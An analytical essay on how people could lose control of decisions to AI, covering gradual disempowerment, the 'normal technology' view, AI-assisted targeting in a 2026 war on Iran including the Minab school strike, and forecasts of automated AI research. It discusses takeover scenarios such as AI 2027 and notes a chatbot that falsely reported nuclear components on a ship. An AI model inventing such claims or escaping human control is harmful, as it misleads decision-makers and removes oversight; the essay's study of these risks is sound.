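Any date given for when it became too late can only be probable. If the power cut in year 5 had hit a hospital instead of a factory, Parliament might have brought the bill back and passed it. Setting a date requires knowing what people could have done but didn't, which is hard for historians and harder for people living through the events. The date also depends on how much influence a person has. A prime minister might still have been able to save the manual controls in year 6, two years after campaigners had lost their influence.

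Kokotajlo accepts some of this, writing that influence might fade over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the fading may already have begun. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, another essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, he argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster, though he says his arguments aren't conclusive. If he is right, a government that waits for faster growth before acting could act too late.

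### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit and colleagues start from competition in trying to explain how people could lose their influence without a takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do. By their definition, people are disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Suppose a company that trades electricity on the grid employs people to check its software's trades. Each year, the checking costs the company £40 million by slowing it down, and catches mistakes that would do £100 million of damage, mostly through blackouts. Only £10 million of that damage would fall on the company. The company therefore gains £30 million a year by dismissing the checkers, while the country as a whole loses £60 million. A rival that keeps its checkers has higher costs and may go out of business.

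The company's calculation would have a different result if the law made it pay for the blackouts. Competition therefore pushes people out of only those decisions where they are slow and somebody else bears much of the cost of their absence. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to include many decisions, including those about investment, hiring and suppliers, and expect states that rely on humans for defence or economic planning to face the same pressure.

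Companies have other reasons to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee, and it pays no social security contributions for software. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over. Few students will spend years learning to run a grid by hand if they think the work will be gone when they finish, and the company can then cite a real shortage of operators as a reason to automate.

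As this goes on, institutions need people less. Workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy. Companies supply what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. States also depend on people, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

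Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done more to keep economies and states tolerable than voting or boycotts have. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines might be in the same position.

By then people have also lost most of their means of objecting. A strike has no force when nobody needs the strikers, and a government that can predict a protest can prevent it. Elections may continue, but ministers who depend on AI to draft and even explain the law have little of their own to offer voters. Landymore (2026) reports in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* that experts already see "cognitive surrender" among users, especially students, who let an AI tool replace their own thinking. Schools might correct this worrying habit,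 but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue even if everyone kept thinking hard, because it works through what people are paid for and what others need from them.

In this account, each machine may do exactly what its owner asks, and none has to scheme. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions.

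The result could be mild or terrible. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before, yet remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power. Joy had already quoted a similar prediction from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competition among robot industries to push the price of necessities beyond human reach.

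The grid's customers reach something like this state in year 9, when their votes and complaints no longer change anything. The system still obeys the company, so control in Bengio and colleagues' sense isn't lost until year 10. But one grid can't disempower a society. The definition applies only if much the same has happened to the society's other institutions, and in that case the disempowerment would not have happened on any particular day.

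### Would people notice, and could they stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this even if they see it coming, because the institutions they would use are under pressure themselves. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. People still have some power to resist in the early stages, through their votes, their wages and their ability to strike, and the year 4 vote was close.

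Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help people pay their bills, but warn that citizens who once funded the state would come to depend on its payments. They would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them. Evidence from oil states lends some support to this concern but doesn't settle it. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was already a stable one and its citizens kept working and paying taxes.

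Kulveit and colleagues also question whether people could keep their influence by owning shares in the AI companies. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, though, so the example is better evidence for a loss of relative influence than for destitution.

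*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories, research laboratories and power grids need a functioning society, at least until machines can run all of it, and decaying institutions may not sustain one. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in almost every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap. If AI stalled halfway, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

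They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more money such a law costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that obeys it alone falls behind the others. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with events. That might work, but a person whose delegate does all the bargaining is in much the same position as the banker who signs every memo the software drafts. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

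### AI as a technology that people can control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan reject much of this view. They argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy slowly, with people in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on splitting intelligence into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, roughly how much it can change in the world. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on the dispute, explains that people who fear superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work) tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful. They therefore concentrate on keeping control of a powerful machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene earlier,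 by deciding how much power a capable machine gets.

On the grid, a better system forecasts demand more accurately, but it can cut off a factory only if someone connects it to the switches and lets it use them. If engineers keep a manual switch that no software can reach, the system can't bypass it by becoming smarter. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment or making a scientific breakthrough.

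They also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, even if its capabilities keep advancing fast. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Such delays would give people time to write rules and notice mistakes. They predict, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

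In their view, human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, and was never fixed by biology. People who work with AI in the ordinary way would then raise their own abilities as the machines improved, and nobody would need an implant to keep up. This is close to Engelbart's view of a person and their tools as one system, and it has the same weakness, that the human share of the system can shrink.

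*Existential and/or Normal Technology* objects that the profit motive and the arms race between the United States and China will speed AI past the obstacles that normally slow a technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that people can't keep control of AI.

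Kulveit and colleagues present a harder problem for them, the claim that people will hand over power themselves because they benefit from doing so. Separating capability from power answers this claim less well than it answers the claim that a clever enough machine will simply take over, to which it is a good answer. In the grid's history, the company connected the system to the switches in year 3, for sound commercial reasons, and then let its skilled staff go. Nobody lost an argument with a superior mind until year 10.

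Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the country needed a better law, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They might recommend a measure like the bill in year 4. Its cost would have fallen on a few companies that could foresee it, while most of the people it would have protected had no reason yet to think about who ran the grid.

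## Military targeting and human approval

To keep people in charge of software, armed forces often require an officer to approve the decisions it prepares. Whether the officer is really deciding depends on how much time there is and what anyone can find out in that time.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it finishes before they understand what it is doing. People may eventually be able to work out any machine's behaviour, but their criticism is useless if it comes after the machine has done its work.

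The power to stop a machine isn't enough either, because someone has to know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. In the same way, people may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even when the machine isn't very fast. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory makes bottles at full capacity until its owner goes bankrupt, because he learned six months too late that he should have stopped it.

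Wiener also discussed the clever Greek slaves whom Donaldson later cited as evidence that intelligence doesn't bring power. Wiener thought such a slave must often have dominated a less intelligent master. He offered no historical evidence, but it is easy to picture a master approving whatever the slave puts in front of him.

A rule requiring human approval makes the machine wait for a signature, but it doesn't stop commanders from wanting those signatures faster, as they did in the 2026 war on Iran.

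### A target every 86 seconds

The Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose what to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The US and Israel began their attack on 28 February and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

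A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each review could take longer than that, because many people can work at once. The table shows the time available for each review if a fixed number of reviewers work all 24 hours and do nothing else.

| Reviewers on duty | One reviewer per target | Three reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
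| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

Even five minutes is enough to look up a building on a public map.

The 86-second average doesn't include work done beforehand. Planners may prepare an opening attack for months or years, and a target that an analyst checked thoroughly in January might need only a quick confirmation in February. In that case, the average greatly understates the review. But preparation helps only if someone keeps the file up to date, and a thick old file can make a target look better checked than it is. The strikes may also have been unevenly spaced. If half had come in the first hour, they would have been seven seconds apart on average. Reviewers presumably also gave the strike on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, far more attention than one on a warehouse.

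There is more direct evidence that time was short. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that work on target lists had once taken hours and now took minutes, leaving less time for extra confirmations. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, which makes it harder to ensure meaningful human control.

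After the first day, the pace fell to an average of roughly 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, and the total reached 13,000 after a month. By July, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Wiener had imagined a machine making this kind of mistake. He wrote that if it learned to fight from a war game whose scoring differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of everything else, even national survival. If Feldstein is right, people made the same mistake themselves, and the software helped them make it faster.

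### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials put the number at 175 or more.

The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls in blue and pink. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, Torpey reports, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received the data. Staff there entered the site into Maven with other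 candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

Press reports differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor took the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were listing overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. They said some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

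The later account follows a longer investigation and probably deserves more weight, but both rely on anonymous officials. Both accounts could also be true. The record was wrong before any software processed it, and people may have failed to correct it partly because they thought the software would.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that engineers could have built the check that users thought they already had, though it is not an admission of fault.

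The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, is even less clear. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Amnesty International USA says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, and that a human made the final decisions. Amnesty accused him of shifting the blame.

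Other safeguards had shrunk before the war. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and nobody from any such team in the Pentagon reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Working all 24 hours of the first day, that one person would have had 86 seconds to review each target.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Lawmakers had demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. United Nations investigators, however, published their conclusion that there were reasonable grounds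 to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

People made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Those checks can improve later decisions but cannot undo the harm already done. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one such check, found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

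### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The people who expected Maven to catch stale records may have shown this bias, but it is hard to distinguish from haste or a shortage of staff after the event. Experiments can separate these causes better than an inquiry can.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to play drone operators. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave an opinion, and the volunteers could change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, volunteers reversed their choice well over half the time, and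 their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

The volunteers weren't trained officers, and they had only a shaky memory of a brief image, so listening to a second opinion made some sense. They also had no way to find out that the robot was guessing. But they had formed a view before the robot gave its answer, unlike an officer who first sees a target on a list of recommendations. Armies could ask reviewers to judge the evidence before they see the software's answer, though this would take time.

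Reliable software may make people less watchful. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recommended targets are sound, and 50 reviewers check 20 each. With only ten bad targets, at least 40 reviewers never see one and come to think approval is safe. Semafor pointed out that more strikes can also mean more mistakes, even when the software is more accurate than people. An error rate of 2% over 100 strikes produces two mistakes, while 1% over 1,000 produces ten.

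Maven was much less accurate than that in an earlier test. It identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. The system has probably improved since then. The error in Minab, though, was a building label that was years out of date, not a failure to recognise objects.

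People can also trust a claim that an AI made up. Torpey describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding.

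The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It also barely applies to software like Maven, which helps draw up target lists while people do the firing. The laws of war require attackers to verify that a target is military, whether or not anyone used AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It isn't clear whether the agreement covers every military decision or only major ones.

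China's written account is even vaguer. Yang and Wang's (2026) report for the state news agency, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention an agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

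The opening attack on Iran would have met Bessent's standard, because the president ordered it and people remained responsible for the targets. But a person could be "involved" just by signing a list of 1,000 targets without reading it.

In November 2024 the White House put a narrower promise in writing. It stated that Xi and President Biden had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These steps might give leaders time to find out whether a machine had made a mistake before they retaliated. But both countries declined to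 join a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

They may also mean different things by autonomy. China tends to call a weapon autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running, according to the news site Breaking Defense. That definition excludes almost any weapon with an off switch, even if its operator cannot tell when to use the switch.

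### Automatic halts in the Flash Crash

Financial exchanges deal with fast trading programs partly by making them stop automatically. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its rate of selling on trading volume, without regard to price or time. Fast-trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster.

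At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The five-second trading halt probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another, since nobody can diagnose a market crash in that time. Many trading firms' own systems also paused when prices moved too far, which gave traders and risk managers longer to look at the market before deciding whether to go back in. But these pauses removed so many buyers that a few shares briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most distorted trades, whereas an army cannot undo a missile strike. Regulators also introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved sharply, which gave people a more realistic chance to respond.

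These halts partly answer Wiener, because the machines stopped without anyone having to notice the danger. People had chosen the thresholds in advance, when they had time to think. A targeting system could work similarly. Intelligence officers are already supposed to check older target data against newer imagery, according to The New York Times. Software could block strikes on targets with old data until someone had done so. This might well have saved the school, but it would also have delayed other strikes. An army that pauses alone gives its enemy time to act, whereas a market-wide halt stops all traders at once. A commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day would have had a strong reason to switch the safeguard off.

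## Estimates of when machines will take the decisions

Few forecasters have estimated when machines will take over important decisions. Most estimate when machines will gain a particular ability, such as doing every job better than a person or doing AI research without human help. Machines can gain such an ability years before or after they start making those decisions. The Pentagon was already using the Maven software when its analysts were still far better at recognising objects, and a cautious government might keep a much more capable system away from its weapons for decades.

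### Forecasts old enough to check

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances by working closely together. His only date came from a study group on Air Force research, which had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

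Machines did very little of that kind of thinking in 1980. The study group's date was right as the earliest possible one, but decades too early as a forecast. The partnership did arrive, and most office workers now take it for granted, but almost any arrival date would have fit a range of 10 to 500 years.

Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years", and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up or plotting graphs. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself. He also noticed that, to an embarrassing degree, he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they needed. A computer that takes over clerical work can therefore change what people decide to do, even if it makes no decisions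 itself.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the argument behind most later forecasts. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

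Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the *I. J. Good* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of such predictions, lists his as incorrect. The missed date does little to weaken his argument that such a machine would start an intelligence explosion. A stronger objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A more intelligent designer may then only keep up with the growing difficulty, in which case progress would not accelerate.

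In 1993 Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, whether in machines or augmented people. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, according to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that impressed many people but was not superhuman in any general sense. The 2030 limit is still ahead, and it seems much less far-fetched now than it did for most of the years since 1993. Vinge also wrote that the human era would end "shortly thereafter", so he treated superhuman intelligence and the loss of human control as nearly the same event.

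Ray Kurzweil put the singularity, his name for a period of change too fast for people to follow, at around 2045. According to *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, he traced the exponential growth of computing power back to vacuum tubes and projected it forward to the point where all computers together would have more of it than all human brains. He expected superhuman AI at about the same time. He has also long predicted human-level machines by 2029. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the technology, so in his view 2045 is not when humans stop making the decisions.

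Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel informally interviewed 37 experts. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, summarizes the interviews in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Kruel asked when AI would be about as good as people, or better, "perhaps unevenly", at science, engineering, mathematics and programming. Twenty people gave full figures, and their median answers were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070.

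By late 2026 AI had met a good part of that description, at least in programming and mathematics, and the wording "perhaps unevenly" makes the description easier to meet. The median estimate of 2035 now looks late, if anything. That is a respectable result for a small survey, though the 20 people who gave full figures may have differed from the 17 who didn't.

Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Pat Hayes, a computer scientist, put the chance at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer, another computer scientist, thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if "our robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

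### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, about a decade after Kruel's interviews, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

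An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date researchers gave for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date they gave for every task, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps "every task" makes people imagine a long list of small jobs, while "every occupation" makes them imagine a surgeon or a chief executive. The phrasing of the question also affected the answers in an earlier version of the survey, from 2016. Researchers gave later dates when asked for the chance of success by a given year than when asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level.

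In 2022 the 50% date for every task was 2060, so it moved 13 years earlier in about one year. The respondents know a great deal about AI, but most have not spent long forecasting it. The survey is now useful mainly as a record of what the field thought before AI agents could do a day's programming.

More recent estimates put the date earlier. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by 2029 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2033. The site's best-known question about general AI requires the machine, among other things, to assemble a model car from written instructions, so an AI that could run a company but had no robot hands to control would not qualify. In May, Goodheart Labs combined several prediction sites and got a median of 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043.

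The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, described several scenarios for 2030 in its 2025 work to avoid relying on a single threshold. On average, the experts gave the fastest scenario a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The best systems of late 2026 already matched parts of this description.

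None of these questions is about who will be in charge. The AI Impacts survey told researchers to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that could do a judge's job better than the judge would count, even if no country allowed it to decide cases.

### Machines that design the next machines

Most forecasters who expect superintelligence soon now rely on a version of Good's argument, applied to AI companies. It has three steps:

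1. AI takes over the coding.
2. AI takes over research taste, which means choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.
3. The AI researchers improve AI faster than people could, which includes making better AI researchers.

By the third step, machines decide what the next machines will be like. People may still own the company and pay for the electricity, but they can no longer judge most of the work. The date these forecasts give for the automation of AI research is therefore probably the closest thing they have to a date for machines taking the decisions.

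*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a detailed story about a fictional American company. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence. In one ending, companies race ahead and AI takes control from people, and in the other, they slow down in time to prevent this.

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. A median can fall after the most likely year because progress may take decades longer than expected but can only be a few years early. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Many readers predictably took the year in the title for a firm forecast.

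In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened. On measures such as benchmark scores, they found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method, and another gave them 75 to 84% on the same data. They were grading their own predictions, though very few people who write about the future publish any precise enough to grade.

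Their forecasts have moved in both directions since. They most often report a forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because new models could do longer programming tasks than expected.

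Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had a similar surprise. In January she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March a model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

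In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method. It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The gain from AI is uplift minus one, so if programmers work twice as fast, uplift is 2 and the gain is 1. The method assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

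In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

The starting figure is much less certain than the calculation. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, but a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, the gain must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to 2030. A 25-fold difference in the starting gain, between 0.04 and 1, shifts the result by only about two years, which makes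 exponential forecasts so persuasive as long as the doubling continues.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the 2027 story. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for roughly the same milestone had been 2035.

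The forecasters changed their minds in public when the evidence changed, which is a reason to take them seriously, but a change that large in ten months is also a reason to doubt the forecast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, and they couldn't settle on why it was wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If it were 1.3 times, with the same share due to AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 and most of the reason for alarm would disappear.

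The simpler methods, which extend recent trends in various ways, mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same reports from one company.

### Code and research taste

Walsh (2026) reports in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI wrote 80% of Claude's codebase. A share of code is a poor measure of speed or control, so this figure doesn't show that the first step is nearly complete. Suppose writing code takes up 30 of a researcher's 100 working hours, and AI does 80% of it instantly. The researcher saves 24 hours and works about 1.3 times as fast. AI has replaced most of the typing but few of the decisions if the researcher still decides what the code should do and checks that it does it, whereas AI is also making many of the decisions if nobody reads the code.

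Evidence about the decisions themselves is scarcer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Efficiency was measured by how much computing it took to reach a given score, so a model that needed 20 hours where the best expert needed 40 would be twice as efficient.

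Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results from the same attempts, regardless of the computing used, and found no acceleration. The models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final answers is improving at the same pace as before. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI research is short of computing or better ideas.

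These results count against the hope that working with AI will keep people ahead. The experts already worked in teams with an AI that did their coding, and a pair of AIs used the computing more efficiently. But the rules barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Nobody tested an expert who could discuss the design with Opus 5.5, as a real researcher would, so it isn't clear that the cyborg period in this field is over.

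People had also chosen the problems and written the scoring rules. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn had two models work without seeing the rules, as researchers usually must. The efficiency of the stronger model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling an improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run.

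Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the result counts less against the models than it would alone. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

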